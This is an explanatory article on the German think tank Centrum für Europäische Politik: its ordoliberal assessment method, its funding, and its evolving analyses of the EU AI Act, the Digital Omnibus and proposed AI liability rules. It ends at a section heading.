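# The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) and its analyses of EU rules on artificial intelligence

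## What cep is and how it assesses EU legislation

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) is a German think tank that reviews draft EU laws, usually while the EU's legislators are still negotiating them. It is based in Freiburg and belongs to a non-profit foundation, the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik. Most of its researchers are economists or lawyers. Its standard product is a short paper on a single EU proposal, with an economic assessment, a legal assessment and a traffic-light rating. Its recent subjects include the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), liability for damage caused by AI, and competition between the companies that build large AI models. The cep is unrelated to the similarly named Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels.

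The regional government in Stuttgart recognised the foundation as a legal entity on 22 June 2005, according to Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's annual report, *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Centrum für Europäische Politik*, gives the usual founding year for the think tank itself, 2006. However, cep's *Curriculum Vitae* for its first head, Lüder Gerken, lists the presidency as starting in 2005. Gerken studied economics and law, and from 1991 to 2001 directed the Walter Eucken Institut, a Freiburg research institute that continues the work of the economist Walter Eucken.

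Gerken ran cep until 2021 and has chaired the foundation's supervisory board since 2022, as Friedrich-August-von-Hayek-Stiftung's *Executive Board* page records. The successor is Henning Vöpel, an economist who had previously led the Hamburg Institute of International Economics. cep has published two starting dates. cep's *Prof. Dr. Henning Vöpel* page has Vöpel as director from October 2021, while on an older team page cep dated the board post from January 2022. Vöpel still leads the organisation. cep's *Board & CEO* page gives Vöpel as chief executive, and so does the foundation's May 2026 entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). (On Think Tanks has a different leader, Andrea De Petris, for 2024 and 2025. That looks like a mistake.)

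The board of trustees gives a fair idea of cep's political leanings. The trustees cep listed in 2022 included Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who took Poland to a market economy; Frits Bolkestein, a former EU commissioner for the internal market; Günther Oettinger, a former EU commissioner for the digital economy; and Jürgen Stark, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board. Roman Herzog, Germany's president in the 1990s, was the founding trustee.

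### Ordoliberalism

*Ordnungspolitik* is a German word for policy that shapes the rules of an economy and leaves the results to the market. It comes from ordoliberalism, the school that Eucken and colleagues developed at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s and 1940s. Eucken's generation had grown up with an economy full of cartels, and concluded that a market without rules can destroy its own competition. Unlike supporters of plain laissez-faire, ordoliberals therefore want a state strong enough to set and enforce the rules of competition, but they don't want it to interfere with prices or investment, or to choose winners. In AI policy, an ordoliberal can consistently oppose a reporting duty and call for tougher action against a dominant company.

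Stiftung Ordnungspolitik says its groundwork comes from Eucken and Friedrich August von Hayek. It asks whether each economic measure only changes the conditions under which people trade or is meant to bring about a particular outcome. The foundation prefers the first kind because it lets companies and consumers adjust to scarcity on their own, even though nobody can predict the exact result. It accepts direct intervention only where the market fails to reach an efficient result and the intervention improves efficiency.

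In a 2020 self-description, cep said that it stood for completing the EU's internal market with no regulatory barriers at internal borders, for dividing powers by the principle of subsidiarity (the EU acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough), and for "minimising regulation and bureaucracy in the EU". In the German version of 2022, cep put the last point more mildly, writing that regulation and bureaucracy should stay within what is necessary. The difference may only reflect a loose translation, but the German wording allows for quite a lot of regulation, since much of it may be necessary.

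In its current mission statement, cep now opens with geopolitical pressure on Europe and wants the continent to strengthen its "sovereignty and competitiveness". It still mentions competition, under the heading of innovation, but no longer mentions subsidiarity, bureaucracy or the internal market.

cep still says on its *About us* page that its work rests on free-market principles, but some of its newer papers follow the newer language of its mission statement. In 2025 several cep departments jointly proposed a levy on imported system software, a tax on the revenue that digital companies earn from their users' contributions, and a fee for network access, all meant to reduce the dominance of American technology companies. cep presented these as additions to the EU's defensive instruments and not as a long-term ideal, but a "digital tariff" is an unusual proposal for an institute devoted to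 open markets. In the same year cep made a more traditional free-market argument against new EU rules that allow governments to subsidise industrial electricity. It objected that such a subsidy pays whole industries for using power when the money could go to investment projects chosen by competition.

### Offices

cep has sister institutes in France and Italy. The Centre de Politique Européenne opened in Paris in 2019 and the Centro Politiche Europee in Rome in 2020, and the three together form the Centres for European Policy Network. Their stated purpose is to help the three countries understand one another's interests and to find market-based solutions on which all of them could agree. Berlin is an office of cep itself, which the foundation registers as its representation in the capital, and it already appeared on cep's letterhead in 2020. Neither the 2020 and 2022 self-descriptions nor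 the current mission statement lists an office in Brussels, which is a little surprising for an organisation whose raw material comes almost entirely from there.

The Paris and Rome institutes publish research focused on their own countries, according to cep's *About us* overview of departments. cep's work on AI is based mainly in Germany, under a department for digitalisation and new technologies whose head works in Berlin. The publication list on cep's *Digitalisation & New Technologies* page has labels for German, French and Italian, and cep employs native-speaker translators, so a French or Italian cep paper on AI may well be a translation from German or English.

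### From proposal to traffic light

cep begins a review when the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a plan. It reviews draft regulations (which bind everyone directly) and draft directives (which member states turn into national law), as well as non-binding documents such as white papers and communications. It aims to publish before the EU decides, while criticism can still change the text. The analysts summarise what the Commission wants, then make separate economic and legal assessments.

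The economic assessment applies the ordoliberal test of whether there is a market failure and whether the measure would correct it at a reasonable cost. Stiftung Ordnungspolitik distinguishes between technical and economic efficiency in this assessment. A law that caps a machine's electricity use illustrates the difference. Technical efficiency concerns only quantities, so a machine that does the same work with less power counts as better. Economic efficiency also takes into account what the lower-power machine costs and how much the saving is worth to the buyer. In the foundation's view, bans and mandates that consider only technical efficiency usually fail to achieve economic efficiency.

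That distinction is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the analyst because the foundation offers no formula for deciding when a market has failed. The costs of an AI rule are also much easier to count than its benefits. A company can estimate what it will spend on documentation, but nobody has a good estimate of what it is worth to stop a hiring program from wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

The legal assessment measures the proposal against the EU's treaties, as the Court of Justice interprets them, and concentrates on three tests.

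cep first checks competence, because the EU may act only where the treaties give it the power to do so. In 2025, for example, the Commission wanted a "28th regime", an optional European company form alongside the 27 national ones. cep's lawyers objected that a new company form adds to national laws rather than harmonising them. If they are right, the EU cannot use its internal-market power under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows a majority decision. All the governments in the Council would then have to agree. Article 114 is also the main legal basis of the AI Act.

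The lawyers next check subsidiarity, which the treaties make binding. Stiftung Ordnungspolitik complains that EU lawmakers often check it only as a formality and often violate it. The third test is proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim and necessary, meaning that no milder means would do, and its burdens must be reasonable in relation to what it achieves. In 2024, cep judged a plan to open up banks' customer data to other companies "neither proportionate nor practicable", according to its *Publication Archive*. The lawyers also examine whether a proposal fits with the rest of European law and with German law.

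The three main legal tests can show that the EU lacks a power, that it should have left a matter to the member states, or that it has gone further than necessary, but not that a law is too weak. A demand for stricter rules must therefore rest either on the economic half of the analysis, where cep may find a market failure that the law leaves uncorrected, or on a conflict with other law, such as fundamental rights. As a result, the method itself produces more objections to overreach than to gaps, which affects any count of cep's criticisms.

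cep's assessment ends with a rating in red, yellow or green, which cep calls its trademark. *Our traffic lights system* lists five standard verdicts behind these colours. The most favourable is that the plan can go ahead unchanged, and the least favourable is that it should not go ahead at all. The other three range from a plan that is fine once the Commission makes the changes cep describes to one so questionable that it should proceed, "if at all", only with them. Because these three verdicts depend on changes, readers learn more from the list of changes than from the colour.

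### Formats and authors

Only the cepPolicyBrief (cepAnalyse in German) follows this full procedure. Among the other formats, a cepAdhoc is a quick comment on a current issue, a cepInput offers an idea on a broader policy problem, and a cepStudy examines a subject at length. An argument in a cepInput is therefore often one researcher's proposal and has not necessarily gone through the double assessment used for a cepPolicyBrief.

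Matthias Kullas, Lukas Harta and Anselm Küsters have each written or co-written more than one of cep's AI papers. Küsters heads the digital department and has degrees in economics, economic history and European law and a doctorate in history, according to cep's *Dr. Anselm Küsters, LL.M* page. In July 2025 Küsters spoke at a conference of the Walter Eucken Institut and the University of Freiburg on what ordoliberals can do about large language models, and in October at a spirits industry forum on AI trends and pitfalls. Most of Kullas's talks in 2025 were on other subjects, such as the EU budget and Bulgaria's adoption of the euro.

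The department has partly moved away from reviewing proposals line by line. Its 2025 publications included a consultation paper on systemic AI risk, a paper on how small companies can comply with the AI Act, and a study of autonomous AI agents that drew on experience with video games and virtual worlds. The department also uses text mining to analyse laws and parliamentary debates.

### Money and independence

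cep describes itself as free from vested interests and party influence. In its older self-descriptions it derived this from its legal status: a German non-profit has to serve the public good, hence cep must be independent. That is an argument about what the law requires. The accounts are better evidence, and they settle part of the question.

| Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, 2025 | Euros |
| --- | --- |
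| Donations | 1,466,921 |
| Other income | 193,028 |
| Staff costs | 1,166,841 |
| Other costs | 280,478 |
| Net assets at year's end | 1,282,083 |

Donations made up 88% of income. The foundation's net assets would cover less than eleven months of spending, so cep depends on each year's donations. The foundation states in the lobby register that it received no public grants above €10,000 and that it does not lobby on anyone's behalf. It lists "economic activity" as its second source of funds but does not say what this consists of.

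Neither the annual report nor the register entry names any donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether technology companies, or the industries that buy from them, help fund cep's papers on how the EU should regulate AI. This is not evidence of influence, and cep's later calls for tougher competition enforcement would probably not serve a large AI company's interests. But readers have to take cep's claim to independence on trust, although disclosing its donors could have supported it.

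On paper, cep does very little lobbying. The foundation first registered as a lobbyist in April 2026 and declared a quarter of one full-time post and at most €10,000 of spending for 2025. The only bill it listed concerned offshore wind and power grids. These figures cover only contact with German federal politics, so they leave out most of what cep does to be heard, including more than 50 studies and analyses a year and a newsletter with over 3,000 subscribers. The list of talks is mildly reassuring about cep's party neutrality. The hosts in 2025 included foundations close to the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP, as one would expect, but also the Greens' parliamentary group. In 2020 cep had 24 staff, with its experts split evenly between economists and lawyers.

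### The AI Act in outline

The main subject of cep's work on AI is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and they must pass a conformity assessment (a check by the provider or an outside body) before sale. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if it is used in certain areas, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems face hardly any new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, with extra duties for the most powerful. Most duties fall on providers, who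 develop a system or model and market it under their own name. Companies and authorities that use AI professionally also have duties, as do importers and distributors. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell there or if people in the EU use their systems' output. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the member states agreed their position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which included rules for the models behind such chatbots. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the text in spring 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages over the following years.

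## How cep judged the AI Act, from the 2021 draft to its application

cep published its review of the Commission's draft in December 2021. Its authors were Matthias Kullas, an economist, and Lukas Harta, a lawyer. Their verdict was friendlier than one might expect from an institute that wants less regulation. Kullas and Harta (2021), in *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, cep's English summary of the review, presented the proposals as "largely positive" and the strict duties for high-risk systems as "right and important". The full reasoning is in the German version, cepAnalyse 27/2021, and its economic half begins with an objection to the whole idea of a law about AI.

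### Regulating the harm or the tool

Harta and Kullas (2021), in *Europäisches Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*, argued that regulation should be technology-neutral. In their view, the EU should base its rules on what it wants to achieve, because a law about AI puts AI at a disadvantage against other technologies, especially established ones. Their example was social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result. The draft banned public authorities from doing this with AI, but it would not have covered an authority that did much the same harm by cutting people's benefits using a points table filled in by clerks. Harta and Kullas proposed a different ban, on machine decisions that significantly affect the rights of a person or company and that no human can correct, for instance because the logic is too complex to check.

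The European Commission wanted a separate law because of how AI systems work. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) refers to their opacity, complexity, bias and unpredictability. *A proposal for AI Change*, an article on the Luiss law review's site, links such traits to six concerns, including safety, the enforcement of rights and the fragmentation of the EU market. Enforcement is probably the best of these reasons, because a job applicant rejected by an opaque model may have no way of finding out what the model relied on, whereas a court can ask to see the clerks' points table.

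This answers cep's objection for part of the Act. Duties to examine training data, measure accuracy and log what a system does would make little sense for a clerk with a table. The harm of social scoring, on the other hand, hardly depends on opacity, so cep chose its example from the part of the draft where its principle is strongest. Its alternative ban also lets opacity back in, since the test is whether a human can check the machine's logic. ITIF, a Washington think tank that shares cep's principle, accepted special rules for risks that only AI poses. Its complaint in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) was that the draft covered far more software than the uninterpretable machine-learning systems that raise such risks. (Not everyone even agrees that the Act breaks the principle. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, an academic article, refers to the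 Act's "technology neutral nature", presumably because the Act does not favour one AI technique over another.)

Parliament and the member states kept the Commission's approach. The adopted Act bans social scoring only when an AI system does it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, again justifies the high-risk rules by citing "specific risks inherent to AI systems".

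Despite their objection in principle, Harta and Kullas accepted most of the draft's structure. They thought strict duties were appropriate for high-risk systems because these are more dangerous. They also liked the limit to specific uses in eight areas, because many systems have both risky and harmless uses and the limit would keep the harmless ones cheap. They welcomed applying the rules to foreign providers, which puts European companies on an equal footing and stops anyone from avoiding the rules by running a system abroad and using its results in the EU.

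The legal assessment was mild too. Harta and Kullas considered Article 114 TFEU the right basis for most of the law and the treaty's data protection article the right one for police use of biometrics. They called subsidiarity "unproblematic". They even defended the Commission's power to add new high-risk uses without a full legislative procedure, because the draft tied that power to clear criteria and ordinary legislation might be too slow for AI.

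### Where cep wanted less

The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, logic-based methods and ordinary statistics. Harta and Kullas objected that this covered software that companies had used for years and nobody would call intelligent. They wanted the definition to consider whether a system learns and decides autonomously. A truly technology-neutral law would hardly need a definition of AI, so this demand makes sense only as a fallback.

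cep got most of what it asked for. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems that merely execute rules written by humans and makes the ability to infer a key characteristic of AI. The list of techniques is gone, and with it the Commission's power to extend it. But the definition still covers logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and a system can count as AI without learning after its release. How much credit cep deserves is hard to tell, because the technology industry wanted the same change. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), its European association, also called the definition "too wide".

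The draft also required providers to develop high-risk systems with error-free and complete data. Harta and Kullas called this impossible. A company's staff records, for example, are never complete, because the company keeps hiring. Article 10 of the adopted Act settles the objection by requiring data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

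The draft gave market surveillance authorities unrestricted access to training data, including remote access, and access to source code on a reasoned request. Source code is usually an important trade secret, so cep wanted authorities to see it only as a last resort. The adopted Act comes close to that. An authority may see the code only if it needs it to assess whether a high-risk system complies, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. cep also considered remote access a serious security risk, but the legislators kept it, subject to security safeguards.

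Harta and Kullas also worried that the ban on harmful "subliminal" influence could cover any AI-supported advertisement that led someone to do something they later regretted. They asked for definitions of "subliminal influence" and "harm". The final ban requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and a recital makes clear that common, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

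For the worst breaches, the draft set a maximum fine of €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, caps fines at €20 million or 4%. Harta and Kullas accepted that fines must deter large corporations, but they saw no reason for a maximum 50% above the GDPR's.

| Maximum fine for a company with €1 billion turnover | 2021 draft | Adopted Act |
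| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | €60 million (6%) | €70 million (7%) |
| Training data that break the rules for high-risk systems | €60 million (6%) | €30 million (3%) |
| Most other breaches | €40 million (4%) | €30 million (3%) |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €20 million (2%) | €10 million (1%) |

The legislators went against cep's view on maximum fines for prohibited practices but followed it for nearly all other breaches. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), gives the new maximums as €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

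cep's comparison with the GDPR was selective. Harta and Kullas wrote that the draft exceeded the rates usual in EU law, but competition law has long allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover, and the Commission had proposed 6% for the Digital Services Act a year earlier. Their other argument was better. Courts had yet to interpret many of the Act's vague terms, and a small company might give up on AI rather than risk a large fine for guessing wrong. Under the draft, a firm with €5 million in turnover faced the same €30 million maximum as a much larger one. The adopted Act reverses the calculation for small and medium-sized firms, which pay at most the lower of the two amounts. For that firm the limit is €350,000 for a prohibited practice and €150,000 for most other breaches.

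### Where cep wanted more

cep's most demanding proposal concerned the conformity assessment. The draft let most providers of high-risk systems check their own products, and required outside bodies only for certain regulated products and some biometric systems. Harta and Kullas called self-assessment misguided. They wanted independent third parties to do every check, because a company that checks itself may do so superficially.

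The legislators rejected cep's proposal for outside assessment. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring software still assess their own systems. The European Parliament and Council noted in the Digital Omnibus that, among the high-risk uses the Act lists by area, outside assessment "currently concerns only biometric AI systems". Even a biometrics provider can avoid it by following a harmonised standard, a technical norm that the EU has officially recognised. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other areas later. cep did not estimate what its proposal would cost or ask whether there were enough qualified auditors. The second omission looks serious in hindsight, since the legislators cited slow progress in setting up the assessment system as one reason for the delays of 2026.

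cep also wanted to separate systems that stay the same after sale from those that keep learning. A provider cannot easily track the risks of a product over its whole life, because the necessary data are with the users, and for an unchanging system Harta and Kullas thought this unnecessary anyway. Learning systems, in their view, needed stricter rules. The adopted Act has no such two-tier regime. It does require providers of learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its next input, but a similar rule was already in the draft and cep did not mention it.

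Harta and Kullas made their demands on biometrics in the legal half of the review, relying on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. The draft restricted police use of real-time identification in public places, such as matching faces on a live camera feed. Harta and Kullas pointed out that it makes no real difference to the people on camera whether the police identify them at once or 24 hours later. They wanted the rule to depend on the reason for the surveillance and its length, and to ban continuous or prolonged use not linked to a specific past event, such as a crime caught on video.

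The final Act adopts much of what cep called for. Police who use delayed identification to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours. They may not use it in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. The Act sets no fixed limit on duration, and it still treats real-time identification more strictly.

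For emotion recognition, and for systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, the draft required little more than telling the people concerned. cep wanted to allow these systems only for a closed list of purposes, and only if they had proved reliable. Harta and Kullas doubted that anyone can read political or sexual orientation from a person's appearance. The legislators listed forbidden purposes instead. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans biometric sorting that infers political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. Most other uses count as high-risk. This is much stricter than the draft but looser than cep's proposal, because uses not on the list remain legal. The AI Act still allows a shop to analyse its customers' moods, for example, if the system meets the high-risk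 requirements.

In cep's English summary, Kullas and Harta called for a ban on social scoring by private companies, but in the German analysis they would have allowed it if people had been clearly informed and had validly consented. A notice buried in the terms and conditions would not have been enough. The ban in the adopted Act covers companies as well as authorities, and consent does not lift it. However, it applies only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated context.

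The last of cep's larger demands concerned the AI Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under the draft, the Commission would chair the Board and set its agenda. Harta and Kullas wanted the Board to be able to act on its own initiative, and wanted national authorities to follow its recommendations or explain why they had not. The final Act gives the chair to a member state and lets the Board issue opinions on its own initiative, but national authorities can ignore these opinions without explaining why. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, still describes the Board's role as assisting and supporting enforcement.

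### After adoption

By May 2024, shortly before the European elections, cep had turned from the text of the Act to the institutions that would apply it. In *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It* (2024), cep's Anselm Küsters complained that the Commission had concentrated on reducing risks and neglected opportunities. Küsters wanted the Commission to use AI for forecasting and routine work, require open-source software in procurement and cooperate more across departments and borders. The paper also recommended that the Commission experiment with policies and improve them step by step, as developers do with software. This comparison is limited because a software company can withdraw a bad update within hours, but a manufacturer that has spent a year preparing for a rule cannot recover the money when the rule changes.

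Küsters (2025) argued in *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe's New Ambitious AI Regulation* that the small companies cep had worried about in 2021 could gain from compliance. The Act makes them examine their training data for bias, which should lead to more accurate products and a better reputation once the excitement about AI fades. This is plausible, but if better data were profitable, many firms would improve theirs without a law. The argument is stronger where customers cannot judge an AI product's quality and a legal standard helps good providers stand out. In its summary, cep also warns small firms of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This overstates the danger for most of them, because their fines are capped at the lower of the two amounts.

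### Overlapping laws and the Digital Omnibus

In late 2025 the Commission opened a "Digital Fitness Check", a consultation on whether the EU's digital laws work together. In *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check*, Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel (2026) replied that the EU had passed more than a dozen major digital laws since 2020 and that these laws often clash in their definitions and enforcement. They saw little value in counting obligations, or in scrapping an old one for each new one, because vague terms and conflicting rules can burden companies more than the number of laws does.

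Most of the examples Küsters and colleagues give come from outside the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open technical interfaces to others. cep supports the aim, but this openness can weaken the data protection guaranteed by the GDPR and the secure design required by the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2021, Harta and Kullas had found a similar conflict within the draft AI Act. The draft required providers to give authorities full access to training data, though providers often store personal data only briefly or not at all. Küsters and colleagues wanted the Commission to settle such trade-offs openly and in advance. They also wanted it to reconsider the main parts of the Data Act, which obliges companies to share data from connected products, because they saw no evidence of widespread market failure. They suggested using generative AI to search all EU digital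 law for conflicting definitions, but gave no example of a conflict found this way.

Their boldest proposal was a European enforcement authority with independence modelled on that of the European Central Bank. It would start by enforcing the DMA and the Digital Services Act and might later coordinate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Under the AI Act the Commission supervises general-purpose models while member states supervise most other systems, and many states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In 2021 cep had wanted to strengthen national authorities against the Commission. By 2026 it regarded decentralised enforcement as a source of inconsistency and preferred a new EU body, which would also limit the Commission's role. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*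 (2026).

The Digital Omnibus began in November 2025 as two proposals, one to amend the AI Act and one to amend data and cybersecurity law. cep's criticism in the Fitness Check paper concerned the second. Küsters and colleagues objected that the Commission's planned single entry point for reporting security incidents would centralise the reports without changing the underlying duties. They took no position on delaying the AI Act. cep's earlier arguments could support either delaying the Act or keeping its dates. In 2021 cep had asked for standards to spell out vague requirements such as accuracy, which would favour waiting until companies have those standards. But the 2026 paper called regulatory stability a major prerequisite for investment, and companies that prepared on time gain little from a late change of date.

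The law now delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one finished standard, on quality management.

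Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus did too little or too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) warns that the proposals could weaken fundamental rights without a full assessment of their effects. cep had also complained that the EU often streamlines its digital rules without thorough impact assessments, so on procedure it is closer to the Delors Centre than its free-market reputation suggests.

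A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, examined the AI Act in more detail. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with companies and civil society groups. They define simplification as clarification, not deregulation. Participants broadly supported the Act's aims, but companies struggled with system classification, documentation and overlapping rules. Civil society groups feared that "simplification" would weaken people's rights. The German AI Association supported the study, and the small, hand-picked sample can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. Still, the study provides evidence from people who have to apply the Act, which cep's paper lacks. It gives only limited support to Küsters on small firms, because the researchers list both a disproportionate burden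 on small companies and compliance as a competitive advantage under the heading of unequal conditions.

Both groups want clearer definitions and more unified oversight, but Hacker and colleagues mostly work within the existing Act. For example, they propose leaving more of the rules for AI in products to sector-specific laws, which legislators did for machinery in the Omnibus. Küsters and colleagues think such adjustments can keep the EU tied to flawed concepts and want it to make a fresh start more often.

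## Liability for damage caused by AI

Companies that break the AI Act risk fines, but these do not compensate the people their systems harm. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on compensation. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have covered claims based on fault, for example against a provider that trained its system on poor data. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers harm from defective products, for which victims do not have to prove fault. The EU adopted the PLD in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AILD in 2025. cep supported the aim of both proposals and most of the means. Its main objections concerned how far the EU may interfere with national courts.

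| | AILD proposal | PLD proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the claimant must show | A breach of a duty that caused the damage | A defect that caused the damage |
| Possible defendants | Anyone at fault, including companies that use AI | Mainly manufacturers, with importers, sellers and platforms as fallbacks |
| Losses covered | Whatever national law covers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
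| National rules that favour claimants more | Allowed | Mostly not allowed |

The difference in which losses are covered matters for AI because a person wrongly rejected by a hiring program loses income, and the PLD does not cover lost income alone.

### How the AILD would have worked

Suppose an employer uses a program to score job applications and rejects a well-qualified applicant because of a low score. The applicant suspects that the provider trained the program on biased data. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act, so the applicant could have used all of the AILD's tools.

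1. The applicant asks the provider for its records on the training data, and the provider refuses.
2. The applicant goes to court, without having to sue for damages first, and presents facts and evidence that make a claim plausible. These could be rejection letters to several equally qualified people over 50. The court can then order the provider to disclose the records, but only as far as necessary and with protection for trade secrets.
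3. If the provider still withholds them, and the applicant sues, the court presumes that the provider breached its duty of care, in this case the AI Act's rules on training data.
4. The court then presumes that this breach caused the low score. The rule must be meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the breach must be reasonably likely to have influenced the score.

The last presumption covers only the link between the provider's fault and the program's output. The applicant would still have to prove that the score led to the rejection, and that the rejection caused a loss for which national law grants compensation. The provider could defend itself by showing that the score had another cause, such as a missing qualification, or that the applicant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without the presumption. For AI systems that are not high-risk, the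 AILD did not provide for disclosure of evidence, and the causal presumption applied only if proof was "excessively difficult".

### Why cep wanted to make proof easier

In *AI Liability* (cepPolicyBrief 1/2024), Kullas and Harta considered the causal presumption appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque. A person harmed by one may not know whether to blame the provider, the seller or the user. They also expected better enforcement to make AI safer, since companies that have to pay for the damage they cause have more reason to obey the AI Act. Walter Eucken counted liability among the basic principles of a competitive economy because he thought whoever takes the profits should also bear the losses. Neither of cep's liability briefs cites Eucken on this, but his reasoning helps to explain why a free-market institute so readily accepted laws that help people sue companies.

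Kullas and Harta cited Stanford University's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of opacity. The best model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 54 out of 100. The index measures how much developers tell the public about their models. A court can order a developer to disclose such information, whereas the causal presumption is needed mostly when even the developer cannot explain a system's decisions. The index therefore supports the disclosure rules better than it supports the presumption. It also covers large general models, not hiring or credit software.

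In the economic part of their brief, Kullas and Harta thought the EU should consider extending disclosure to AI systems that are not high-risk, because evidence about those systems is no easier to get. They also wanted the directive to define "excessively difficult".

Kullas and Harta were less sure about an exception in the AILD's recitals. The directive was not meant to apply where an AI system had merely provided information and a human had made the decision. They saw good reasons for this. The injured person can sue the human, and companies can use imperfect AI while they are still improving it. But people sometimes trust a machine's recommendation so much that the human decision is a formality.

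Kullas and Harta looked for the boundary in a December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the score when deciding whether to lend. The GDPR protects people from harmful decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that the score itself counts as such a decision if it plays a determining role in what the bank does. By analogy, the provider of a hiring program could not escape liability with a contract telling employers to treat the score as information only if recruiters in practice reject everyone with a low score. Kullas and Harta noted that providers could become "victims of their own success", since people rely most on the systems that work best.

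The analogy is reasonable but may not hold, because the Court was interpreting a data protection right, and a national court hearing a damages claim could read the AILD's exception differently. Applying the analogy would also leave providers unsure of their legal position until a court had examined how their customers behave.

### Does Article 114 cover rules of evidence?

cep's most fundamental objection was that the EU may not have had the power to pass the AILD at all. The Commission relied on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market power. Kullas and Harta conceded several points to it. The EU may harmonise national laws before they diverge, if new trade barriers are likely, and some member states already had plans for AI liability rules. The EU may also harmonise only part of a field, such as disclosure and the burden of proof.

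However, harmonisation under Article 114 must improve the internal market by removing either obstacles to free movement or appreciable distortions of competition. Kullas and Harta doubted that the AILD did either. They saw no obstacle to free movement, because a provider can sell the same system in Spain and Sweden whatever the rules of evidence in those countries' courts. On distortions, they relied on the Court's 2000 judgment on tobacco advertising. As they read it, national differences count if they lead to different production costs, but not if they affect profits in some other way. They argued that rules on the burden of proof affect only profits.

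The brief calls the legal basis doubtful and proposes no other. The summary on cep's website, *AI Liability (cepPolicyBrief)* (Kullas, 2024), states more bluntly that the law "should not be based on Art. 114 TFEU".

The Commission said the AI Liability Directive was meant to improve the internal market through "uniform rules for certain aspects" of liability, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Supporters stressed uncertainty, and The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* complained that companies don't know which of 27 legal frameworks they will face. TCI Law's *AI Liability* cites a 2020 survey in which liability risk was the most important obstacle to companies' use of AI. But that result shows only that companies worry about liability, and they might worry just as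 much under a uniform rule, especially one that makes it easier to sue them.

The claim about production costs is the weakest step in cep's argument. A year earlier, cep's analysts had expected easier product liability claims to raise prices and insurance premiums, and premiums are a cost. Even so, cep was probably right that the distortion of competition is small. The law of the country where the damage occurs generally applies, so a French and a German provider selling in Spain face the same Spanish rules. The Commission has a better case on obstacles to trade. Learning and insuring against 27 sets of rules costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which could keep small companies out of some countries. It is hard to say whether that would satisfy the Court, which requires more than an abstract risk of obstacles.

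The AILD also weakened the Commission's case by setting only minimum standards, because countries could have gone further and differences between national rules would have continued. Kullas and Harta welcomed this freedom, although it reduced the benefit to the internal market that they found missing. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, later used the same feature to defend the withdrawal, arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules.

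### Disclosure before a lawsuit, and only by defendants

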